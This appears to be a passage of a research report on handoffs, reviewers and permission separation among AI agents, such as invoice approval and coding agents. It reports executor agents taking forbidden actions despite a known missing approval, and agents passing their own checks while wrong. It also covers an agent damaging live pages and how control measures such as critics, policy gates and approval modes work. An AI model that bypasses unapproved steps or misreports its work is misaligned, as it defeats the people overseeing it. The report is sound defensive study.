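*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a requirement reaches the next role in weaker words. In one example, the task is to send out a redacted summary about a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review before such a document is shared externally, and nobody has approved this one. A reviewer with access to the full records notices the missing approval, marks it as a reason to stop and suggests requesting it. The handoff then describes the approval as a formality that can follow later and shouldn't cause a missed deadline. The next agent, the executor, acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests the send anyway.

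Sun and colleagues call such a requirement a blocker. It has four parts: an instruction to stop, the condition that someone must meet first, the person or team with authority to resolve it, and a permitted alternative in the meantime. The handoff in the example still mentions the condition but omits the instruction to stop, so a search for missing facts could find nothing wrong.

In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues varied how the handoff was produced across 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In every episode, the reviewer had correctly identified the blocker. The executor could read the handoff, the goal and a list of possible actions, but not the full policy or the approval records. The underlying permissions stayed fixed, so no executor could have acted on a newly granted approval.

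| Treatment of the blocker | Blocker lost its force | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Left for the next role to settle (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised several times (multihop compression) | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Set beside a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

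In ownership deferral, a named duty to obtain approval becomes an optional check for the next role. Executors took a forbidden action in 60.8% of episodes with this kind of handoff. Multihop compression, in which a model simulated a series of summaries, damaged almost every blocker but led to forbidden actions only about half as often. The amount of damage to a handoff is therefore a poor guide to what the executor will do, because that also depends on how the executor treats the handoff.

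The tasks were synthetic and Sun and colleagues deliberately altered the handoffs, so these results are not estimates of how often handoffs fail in companies. The executors also had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop just because of a caveat, which made a weakened requirement more dangerous than it would be with a suspicious reader.

The rate of forbidden actions also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, including the unaltered handoffs, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while one configuration of DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in an average of 58.3% of episodes. More reasoning wasn't always safer. In a smaller set of 68 episodes per model, GPT-5.4 took forbidden actions in 17.6% of episodes with extended reasoning and in none without it.

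Sun and colleagues repaired 64 damaged handoffs to test whether the damage had caused the failures. Before the repair, they ran each handoff through two executors, which recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and took a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four parts restored, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to 0%. The repair also updated the handoff's status fields and replaced its recommended action, so it did more than add a reminder.

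### Losses that nobody arranged

Handoffs also lose details when no researcher has altered them. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build other agents for simulated businesses. In the test system, an orchestrator interviewed a customer and delegated the programming to a coding agent, which saw only the orchestrator's written instructions.

One job was to build a program that checks documents for policy violations. Each document would arrive in a field called "file_data". The orchestrator had this name but told the coding agent only that the text was "whatever is in the input". The coding agent guessed three wrong field names, so the finished program never read the contract under review.

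Srivastava and colleagues found this kind of loss in 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%. All 29 concerned attached documents, which only three of the seven tasks used, and the rate for those three tasks was 29 of 126 builds, or 23%. They counted exact field names because these either appear in the code or don't. They expect that orchestrators also failed to pass on business rules and customers' answers, which are much harder to count.

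Stronger models lost the field name less often. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in 18 builds each, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in 4, and the much weaker GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8. With only 18 builds, a model with no losses could still have a true loss rate of up to about 15%. The document-checking programs affected by a loss scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the others. Some of that gap is probably because weaker models both lost more details and wrote worse programs.

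The orchestrator already knows a field name, but a lesson is harder to pass on if the writer has only half learned it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied this in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and an agent must discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. An agent that starts without the rules fails on its first attempt, or life, but one that receives them in 300 characters nearly always succeeds.

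Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that each played one life. Each agent in the chain left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. With all six models, the chain learned less than the single agent. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life. In the later lives, the chain fell 19% to 48% short of the single agent's gains from experience.

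Further tests separated the possible causes. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores in the ten worlds where its chain lost the most.

| What each new life could draw on | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| An equally short note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| One agent's memory of every earlier life | 4.24 |

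A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had been there from the start, so replacing the agent did no harm. Letting the note's writer consult the full record recovered 1.82 of the 2.59 points between the top and bottom rows without lengthening the note, so the note's length wasn't the main problem either. Liu attributes this to observations that make sense only beside later ones. A writer who doesn't yet see why an observation matters leaves it out, and the next agent can't recover it. The effect in those ten worlds was larger than average; over all 56, consulting the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

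But a complete record doesn't always help. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026), one model took over another's half-finished programming work. The 58,000 runs used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works. When a cheaper model started and a stronger one finished, handing over the complete record closed only 47% of the quality gap between the Claude models and 36% between the GPT models.

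When a cheaper model started the work and a stronger one finished it, the stronger model did better if it received the edited files without the record of how the first model had produced them. That closed 64% of the gap for Claude and 84% for GPT. The weaker model's reasoning appears to have misled the stronger one. When a stronger model started and a cheaper one finished, the stronger model's reasoning guided the cheaper one, and removing the record cut recovery from 50% to 28% for Claude and from 79% to 53% for GPT.

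Continuing poor work was expensive as well. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.72 per task when it worked alone, but when it inherited Claude Haiku 4.5's full record, the total was $1.61, including Haiku's share. Throwing away Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90 in total, and the results were as good as when Opus worked alone. If the same pattern holds outside programming, a strong approver should receive the proposal and the original documents, but not a weaker preparer's whole train of thought.

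### Five handoffs in a row

Small losses accumulate when work passes through many roles. If each handoff preserves a requirement with probability p, and the losses are independent, the chance that it survives n handoffs is

P = pⁿ

If p is 97%, about 94% of requirements survive two handoffs, 91% survive three, 89% survive four and 86% survive five. The table shows how quickly survival declines at other values of p.

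| Preserved at each handoff | After two | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 99.6% | 99% | 98% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 97% | 94% | 86% | 74% |
| 89% | 79% | 56% | 31% |

The three-role invoice process has only two handoffs, one from preparer to approver and one from approver to payer. An orchestrator that adds research, summarising and planning stages could easily reach five. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a month, and 200 of them carry a condition that should stop them. If each handoff preserves 97% of the conditions it receives, five handoffs would lose about 28 of the 200. A lost condition costs money only if no later check stops the payment, so the break-even calculation must count only those cases as losses.

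The 89% row comes from Liu's chains, where a correct fact in one GPT-6.1 Sol note reappeared in the next 89% of the time. Retention in those chains also depended on what each agent found by exploring the world for itself, and about 14% of missing facts turned up in the next note. An approver that can't open the original records has no comparable way to recover a lost requirement.

Independence is also a strong assumption. Suppose that 3% of requirements are so awkwardly phrased that every agent drops them, and agents always keep the rest. The first handoff then loses that 3% and later ones lose nothing, so 97% survive however long the chain is. Losses can also accelerate. In one test by Sun and colleagues, a light summary involving one handoff weakened 25% of blockers. Independence would predict 44% after two such handoffs, but a normal summary involving two weakened all of them. The two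 procedures differed in more than the number of handoffs, so the comparison is only suggestive. Testing each handoff separately would miss such effects, so a company would have to follow real requirements through its own whole chain.

### Keeping the requirement intact

A simple remedy is to use fixed fields instead of free text for the parts of a requirement that must survive the handoff. When Sun and colleagues had a model shorten the handoff but keep its structure, 27.8% of blockers still became weaker, yet no executor took a forbidden action.

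Some fields were more useful than others. In a separate test, executors acted wrongly in 81.2% of episodes with damaged handoffs. Restoring only the condition, such as the missing security approval, reduced this to 73.4%, while restoring only the instruction to stop reduced it to 0%. For the invoice, a field that reads "do not pay" would therefore probably be better at preventing a wrong payment than a note that procurement's review is pending. The other fields are still necessary because someone eventually has to resolve the problem, and an order to stop doesn't identify who can.

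Structuring the notes didn't help Liu's chains. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57 when it had to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open, and 1.65 with an ordinary note of the same length. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' results, because their reviewer already knew the requirement and the fields kept it from gradually being lost. Liu's agents hadn't worked out the rules yet, so the ledger couldn't supply them.

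Access to the source record helps in both situations. Letting the writer consult it recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for the stronger GPT-6 Astra in the worlds where each had lost the most, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. To prevent the loss of field names, Srivastava and colleagues similarly propose giving the coding agent the specification as a file, though they hadn't yet tested this in their own system. When Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ran in their developers' own coding software, where the agent that writes the code also reads the specification file, none failed to read an attachment.

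The approver in the three-role invoice process already has such access, but using it takes more computation. An approver that reads a 6,000-token invoice file as well as a 500-token summary processes 13 times as much text as one that reads only the summary. Reading the original invoice may also expose the approver to hidden instructions that a summary would leave out.

A third remedy is to check for permission again immediately before acting. Sun and colleagues left the 64 damaged handoffs unchanged and told the executors to look for visible authorisation, which cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. A strict instruction to check authorisation, the result of a simulated permission lookup, or an instruction to request human approval each cut them to 0%. All of these changed only what the model read, so a policy gate that queries procurement's own records would enforce the check more firmly.

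The check protects a single action but doesn't repair the record. In those tests, 95.3% of the handoffs still failed to present the blocker as a reason to stop, and any later role that relied on them would have the same problem. The tests also can't measure how many false refusals such a check would cause, because every task had an unresolved blocker.

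## How many errors does a separate reviewer catch?

A last-minute authorisation check can stop a payment that lacks procurement's approval, but it can't detect a wrong amount on an approved invoice. Detecting that kind of error takes judgement, so the value of a separate approver depends on how many of the preparer's mistakes it catches. Most measurements of this come from programming, where researchers can check the work afterwards with hidden tests.

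### Seventeen ways to check an agent's work

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking a coding agent's work. Seven models attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands, and from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs that Ganz and colleagues also used.

Some designs told the agent at the start to run its finished work and fix any faults, and others reminded it to do so after it edited files. Designs with completion checks reopened the job when the agent tried to stop. The remaining designs passed the finished work to a separate critic model, which sent its findings back to the agent for repair.

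| Approach | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Self-check at completion | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | up to 1.76 | up to 1.56 |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

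Gains are in percentage points, averaged over the seven models, and each range covers the designs in that group. Costs include the critic and the repairs, and are given as multiples of the cost without added checking.

The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheap model, regardless of which model had done the work. It started in a fresh context with the task and the agent's changes, and in half of the designs it also received the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It could run its own commands in the agent's sandbox but had no permission to modify the work. It was instructed to list the task's requirements, test each one by running the product, and treat the agent's claims as unproven.

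Qwen3.7-Plus costs between a sixth and a quarter as much per token as Qwen3.7-Max, one of the models it reviewed, which helps explain the small overhead. By comparison, dividing the whole task under an orchestrator nearly quadrupled the number of turns.

With the best critic designs, review and repair raised average success from 55.1% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench and from 70.9% to 77.5% on SWE-bench Verified, removing 21% and 23% of the failures respectively. The weakest critic designs removed about 13%. These figures are net of any work that was right before the review and wrong after it.

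One critic found a fault in a Python program that Qwen3.7-Max had rewritten from COBOL. The program kept account balances and had passed all of the agent's own tests. The critic tried a transaction that pushed a balance below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original format had no room for, so the record came out one character too long. The agent reproduced the fault and repaired it.

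Zhang and colleagues' critic had less power than someone who approves payments. If it objected, the agent went back to work, but the software accepted the next version without another review. In one run, the critic correctly reported that GLM-5.2's program failed to clean up after a cancelled job, but the agent ran out of time before finishing the repair, and the study counts the run as a failure. An approver who could withhold consent would have prevented the loss, because an approver can refuse work even when nobody can fix it. But with that power, the critic would also have wrongly refused work each time it raised a false alarm.

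### Gains and losses by model

How much the critic helped depended heavily on which model had done the work. Each range below covers the four critic designs.

| Model that did the work | Change on Terminal-Bench | Change on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +10.7 to +19.0 | −1.1 to +4.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +6.7 to +13.3 | +2.3 to +5.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 to +9.5 | −3.4 to +5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.0 to +14.3 | 0.0 to +6.9 |
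| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.0 to +7.1 | −3.4 to +3.4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | −1.2 to +8.3 | +13.8 to +20.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +5.4 to +11.9 | +6.9 to +13.8 |

Review lowered the score slightly in 5 of the 56 combinations of model, benchmark and critic design, and made no difference in 6. The SWE-bench percentages are consistent with 87 runs per model, so a fall of 3.4 points would be a difference of three runs, which could easily be chance. Kimi's fall of 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench would be a difference of one run.

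Much of the average gain on SWE-bench Verified comes from Kimi. Without it, the average gains for the four critic designs fall from 3.9–6.6 points to 1.9–4.8. Zhang and colleagues also picked tasks of mixed difficulty and adjusted the SWE-bench set to include some with room for improvement. An agent that already solves nearly every task has fewer points to gain.

They ran a further test on 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game or a 3D scene. People who didn't know which version a critic had reviewed preferred the reviewed one more often, by 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points depending on the design. Much of that margin again comes from one model. With a critic that saw only the task and the changes, the margin was 82.8 points for Qwen3.8-Max and 7.6 to 12.9 points for the other six models.

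Additional review brought smaller gains. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 62.7% of tasks at $0.47 per attempt with one critic and one round of review. Four independent critics raised this to 65.8% at $0.62, and four successive rounds raised it to 66.1% at $0.77. Rounds cost more because the agent has to resume work after each one. Based on these figures, the first critic cost roughly $0.90 to $1.60 per additional success, and the next three together cost about $5 per additional success. A second round lowered Kimi's success rate from 60.7% to 58.3% but raised Qwen3.7-Max's from 59.5% to 70.2%.

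### Why agents miss their own mistakes

The most effective of Zhang and colleagues' completion checks told the agent that an automated verification had found the task incomplete, although no verification had taken place. When the software sent this message before time ran short, the average gain was 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified gain nearly equals the best critic's 6.6, so some of the benefit of review may come from making the agent work longer. But the false message sent every agent back to work, whether or not anything was wrong, and designs of this type cost about one and a half times as much as no checking.

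Rechecking can also spoil good work. One task was to set up a web server that publishes whatever a user pushes to a code repository. When the software prompted Kimi to recheck its setup, Kimi pushed test text to the live pages and left it there, and the final tests failed. An agent that checks its own payments through a live bank connection could do similar damage. A reviewer with read-only access to the work avoids this risk.

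In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked out where self-checking fails. They ran ten agents on Terminal-Bench and used AI judges to identify when each agent first had a complete solution. They then recreated that moment in a fresh environment and ran the official tests to see whether the solution was right before the agent started checking it.

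Agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases but detected only 61.4% of their wrong solutions. They repaired only 49.4% of the errors they detected, so they found and fixed about 30% of their wrong solutions. Across the ten models, detection ranged from 49% to 72% and repair from 24% to 76%. Models that repaired more errors also had higher final scores, with a correlation of 0.98.

Passing the check was weak evidence that a solution was right, since only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct. The figure is low because both the first solutions and the checks were poor. Luo and colleagues' rates imply that only about 31% of first solutions were correct, so even a good check would have let many wrong ones through. The same check means something different where errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer with these detection and false-alarm rates examines 1,000 payments, of which 50 are wrong.

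| | Wrong payments | Correct payments |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer raises an objection | 31 | 93 |
| Reviewer passes the payment | 19 | 857 |

About 98% of the payments that pass are now correct, up from 51.5%. But only a quarter of the objections are right, compared with 93% of the error signals in the study. As the preparer improves, false refusals make up a larger share of the reviewer's mistakes.

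Self-checking can improve with training. Luo and colleagues let small Qwen models produce a first solution, had the stronger GLM-5.2 check and repair it, and trained the small models on the successful continuations. The small models' success rate on Terminal-Bench rose by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. As agents get better at finding their own mistakes, they leave fewer for a separate reviewer, and those are likely to be the harder ones.

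### How independent is the reviewer?

A fresh context keeps the reviewer from just accepting the preparer's reasoning, but two copies of one model may still make the same mistake. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verification Mirage* with six small open models that answered questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or how many lesions are visible. When each model judged its own answers in a fresh context, it accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

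To test whether the models were lenient with everyone or especially with themselves, Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. They adjusted for each judge's general leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were. The odds that a judge would accept a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

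Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the question again did not help much either. In 79.0% of cases, the model repeated the original error or gave a compatible one. Over five rounds in which the model's verdict guided its next attempt, it corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of its initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

The 71.0% would be a poor estimate for invoices because the models were small and medical images are unusually hard for them. In a separate comparison, five models accepted wrong answers to general image questions 22 to 34 percentage points less often than to medical ones. The preference for a model's own errors is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in all six models after the adjustments.

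A reviewer built on a different model may still miss errors, because different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average on the leaderboard with 71 models, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% by chance.

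A reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the proposal will approve any error it shares with the preparer. Kim, Garg and colleagues observed this when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself because it marked shared errors as correct.

Buying from a second supplier gives limited protection against shared errors. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often on the smaller leaderboard and 6.6 points more often on the larger one. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on the larger leaderboard. These effects are small compared with the agreement that remained between models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often. A company that upgrades both the preparer and the approver may therefore make fewer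 errors overall but have a larger share of them get past the approver.

### A second model as the second reviewer

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a different model catches different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each, 150 in all. The reviewers were Claude itself and three models from OpenAI and Google.

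Song scored the reviews mainly by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are right, and is high only if both are high. Moving Claude's review from the original conversation to a fresh session raised its F1 only from 27.1% to 28.6%, which could be chance. A second review in the same conversation scored 21.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, not significantly better than Claude in a fresh session, and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, lower than Claude in a fresh session.

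In the clearest result, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. On the 145 errors for which both results were available, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant.

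The data also have serious problems. Song excluded one run of Claude's reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so they may not have been genuine model output. The remaining records of Claude's reviews can't be checked against raw output either. Other pairings of Claude and GPT-5.4 runs found as few as 44.7% of the errors, so the headline result is the top of a range. A program matched findings to errors, partly by comparing keywords with descriptions in Korean. Two-thirds of Claude's reviews in the main run were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors they found.

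Planted errors are also limited because whoever plants them knows they are errors, whereas companies worry about the errors that the preparing model made without recognizing them as errors. Song's experiment therefore can't show the preference for one's own mistakes that Jin and colleagues measured. A company that tests its approver only on deliberately altered invoices could likewise overestimate how well the approver catches errors, and the test would be better if it included real mistakes from the company's own agent.

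### How much two reviewers miss together

The overlap between two reviewers determines how much the second one is worth. Suppose that each misses a share m of the errors, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss half the errors and their misses are independent, they jointly miss 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If their misses correlate at 0.5, they jointly miss 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 37.5%. If the correlation is 1, they jointly miss 50%, because the second reviewer catches no errors that the first missed.

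The share of all errors that the first reviewer misses and the second catches is m × (1 − m) × (1 − ρ), where m is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 halves the benefit of a second reviewer, whatever the miss rate, but the company still pays full price for the second review. If the first reviewer stops 50 of 100 wrong payments of $2,000 each, an independent second reviewer would stop 25 more and save $50,000. A second reviewer whose misses correlate at 0.5 with the first's would stop 12 or 13 more and save about $25,000.

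Song's counts allow a rough estimate of ρ for two different models. In the main pairing, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. Both missed another 65. Independent reviewers with those detection rates would both have missed about 54, and the difference corresponds to a ρ of about 0.31. The data have too many problems for the exact value to mean much, but a positive correlation is consistent with Kim, Garg and colleagues' finding that models from different companies fail together more often than chance would predict.

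### What the reviewer can see and test

Zhang and colleagues tested critics that saw only the task and the agent's changes, and critics that also saw the full record of its work. On Terminal-Bench, critics with the full record did better, with average gains of 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 for critics without it. Results were mixed on SWE-bench Verified, and critics without the record did better on the visual tasks. Reading the record made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing critics only the task and the changes by default.

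Song also tried withholding the original request from the reviewer, so that it judged only the work itself. F1 rose by 3.0 percentage points for the lightest model and 2.2 for the next lightest, and barely changed for GPT-5.4. Song did not test whether these differences were significant. A payment approver could hardly work this way, because without the purchase order it would have nothing to compare the invoice with.

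A reviewer's ability to test claims seems to matter more than how much it reads. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as worker and reviewer, which should be the worst case for independence. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted a range of office tasks, ten times per task. Each model then compared its own ten attempts, looked for evidence in the source files and revised the best attempt. Scores rose by an average of 6.2 percentage points for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude over a single attempt.

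The paper illustrates the method with three attempts to report a company's annual revenue. Two take 100 million from a draft report, and the third takes 120 million from the final version. A majority vote would pick the wrong figure, but the file history shows that the final report replaced the draft. All three attempts also give the amount in dollars, although the source is in euros. Comparing the attempts can't reveal that mistake, so a separate check looks for evidence against the points they agree on.

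Such shared mistakes are common. On a set of tasks from banking, law and consulting, when all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right answer in 74% of cases, but the most frequent answer was right in only 47%. Approval by several copies of one model is therefore poor evidence that a payment is correct.

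A reviewer with the same files and tools but without the procedure and written checklists achieved only about half of the improvement from choosing the best attempt. The method is also expensive. Zhang, Han and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each. At that rate, ten attempts at one task cost about $40 before any review, which might be reasonable for an acquisition but not for a routine invoice.

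Jin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with medical images. They had a model define one small visual difference between an answer and an alternative, then look for that difference without seeing either answer, instead of asking it whether the answer was right. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong approvals but also 12.1% of the right ones. The equivalent for an invoice would be for one role to read the account number on the supplier's record without seeing the payment proposal, and for a program to compare that number with the one in the proposal.

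### Reviewers that added little

A reviewer without new information can cost a lot and change almost nothing. Hospitals must remove names, dates and other identifying details from patients' notes before researchers can use them. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a second agent would make this more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the details, and Claude Opus 4.8, the auditor, compared the result with the original and restored anything that Sonnet had removed unnecessarily. The auditor could edit the text, so it had more power than a reviewer in the strict sense.

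Over five trials, the pair averaged an F1 score of 0.906 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.907 for Sonnet working alone with detailed instructions. The pair cost about six times as much per note. None of the 14 multi-stage designs improved on the single pass. Running the pair three times and taking a majority vote did not help either, because the runs tended to remove the same harmless text.

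The first agent lacked knowledge of the hospital. Its original instructions listed the legal categories of identifying detail but didn't mention that "TCH" stands for Texas Children's Hospital. Adding four categories of local identifiers to the instructions recovered 48 of the 61 identifiers that Sonnet had missed. The comparison of designs used only 10 notes, which Palacios and colleagues chose because the models and the human annotators disagreed most about them, so it can't rule out small differences. Even so, correcting the invoice agent's outdated procedure would likewise cost less than adding an approver.

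In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution*, Iqbal, Asif and colleagues (2026) added a reviewer to a system that decides whether a file is ransomware, software that locks a victim's data and demands payment. Conventional programs examined each file and gave it a risk score. When their results conflicted, a small language model reviewed the scores and could confirm the verdict or raise or lower it by one level. It received only the programs' output, not the file.

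| | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware detected | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| F1 | 0.9376 | 0.9417 |
| Average delay | 111 ms | 6.6 s |
| Delay that 5% of files exceeded | 218 ms | 22.75 s |
| Cost in the study's own units | 6.65 | 14.07 |

The reviewer examined 31.1% of the 12,439 files. It caught 330 more ransomware files but also raised 320 new false alarms. These effects nearly cancelled out in the F1 score, which rose by only 0.0041. Adding the reviewer doubled the cost and made the longest delays about a hundred times longer.

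In practice, the reviewer would raise more false alarms for each extra detection than it did in the test, because half of the test files were ransomware. The test ratio was one to one, which a hospital that could lose its records to one missed file might gladly accept. If only one file in 1,000 were ransomware and the reviewer behaved as it did in the test, it would catch about 5 more ransomware files among 100,000 files and raise about 5,100 more false alarms. The security team would have to clear nearly a thousand harmless files for each additional attack it stopped.

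## Are the roles' permissions separate in fact?

A reviewer that spots a wrong payment prevents a loss only if the system enforces permissions that block payments the reviewer hasn't approved.

### Counting who has to take part

Chen and colleagues developed AuthorityLens, a method that examines outcomes instead of permission settings. The tester lists outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder or reading a file of passwords. For each one, the tester looks for groups of participants that can bring it about but could not if any one member were removed. A participant is a person or agent with separate permissions.

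Their example is a bank that compensates a client. If the agent handling the case has no access to payments, no group can compensate the client. If that agent can pay directly, it needs nobody else. If it can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve one, the smallest group that can compensate the client has two members. Giving the case handler direct access increases what the bank's system can do. Adding the reviewer doesn't change what the system can do, but it raises the number who must take part.

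Two figures summarise a whole system:

system authority = outcomes within reach / outcomes on the list

authority separation = sum of the smallest group sizes / outcomes within reach

Suppose a company tests its invoice process on four outcomes. Paying an invoice requires both the preparer and the approver. Changing a supplier's account number requires only the preparer, because somebody gave it that permission for convenience. No group can raise the payment limit or delete a log entry. System authority is 2/4, or 50%, and authority separation is (2 + 1)/2, or 1.5. The preparer alone can redirect every later payment to that supplier, which the average doesn't show, so the company also needs to check each outcome individually.

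### Three coding agents in thirteen configurations

Chen and colleagues applied the method to the coding agents OpenAI's Codex, Anomaly's OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. Their permission modes are settings that determine which actions the agent may take and which need approval. The list of 599 outcomes covered files, networks, passwords, software releases, databases and other applications.

| Product and mode | Outcomes within reach | Average participants needed |
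|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, a second model approves | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, building | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, planning | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 552 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, automatic editing | 552 | 1.69 |
| Gemini CLI, automatic editing with model review | 552 | 2.67 |
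| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" | 552 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" with model review | 552 | 1.99 |

Codex's full-access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 possible in both approval modes, but it lets the coding agent bring about all 599 alone. In the approval modes, 279 outcomes need two participants and the other 318 need one, an average of (318 + 2 × 279)/597, or 1.47 participants per outcome.

OpenCode's planning mode has the same authority as its building mode over every outcome on the list, and neither mode needs the user's consent for any of them. A user could easily mistake the planning mode for a safe mode because it restricts how the agent edits files. Gemini CLI's planning mode does limit the agent's authority, because it removes the command line and leaves only 76 outcomes within reach.

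In Gemini CLI's other modes, an optional reviewing model, when turned on, must approve 541 of the 552 outcomes. This adds an average of 0.98 participants per outcome (541/552) without changing what the system can do. In the default mode, the user must also confirm 473 of the outcomes, so most outcomes need the agent, the user and the reviewing model.

These averages probably make the products look better than they are, because if the testers overlooked a way to bring about an outcome, the true number of participants needed can only be the same or lower. The method also gives every outcome equal weight and ignores how likely it is. It counts a reviewer as a full participant even if it approves everything, so it can't show whether reviewers judge independently. The results apply to particular versions of the three products and could change with an update.

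### More agents with the same authority

Chen and colleagues call it authority separation when an added agent becomes necessary for an outcome, and authority replication when the added agent can produce the outcome alone. With replication, more agents can make a wrong payment, and each payment still needs only one of them.

To tell the two apart, the method also scores each participant. For every outcome, the participant earns 1 divided by the size of the smallest qualifying group that includes it, or nothing if no such group exists. The score is the average over the whole list. When Codex asks the user for approval, the coding agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 together with the user, so its score is

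(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

The user scores 0.233. With full access, the agent's score rises to 1.

Codex can also start more agents to share the work. Each scores 0.764, and the original agent's score stays at 0.764 however many it starts. In OpenCode, even the helper meant for exploring code scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. Gemini CLI has a general helper that matches the main agent in most modes, an investigator that scores at most 0.115 because it can only read, and a help agent that scores zero. Adding model review does lower the main agent's score, from 0.916 to 0.468 in Gemini CLI's "Yolo" mode.

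One participant in Codex, the model that approves requests in place of the user, can also bring about 134 outcomes by itself. These must be among the 318 outcomes that need only one participant, so the roles are still separated for the other 279. But this model isn't a reviewer in the strict sense, and an error in it could do harm even if the coding agent requested nothing.

### Can a program replace the second agent?

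A policy gate can also limit the first agent, as can a sandbox, which blocks its access to files, networks and commands. In Chen and colleagues' terms, both can remove outcomes from the system, whereas a reviewer can still allow them by consenting. The people who write the rules then take part in every decision in advance, provided that the agent can't edit the rules.

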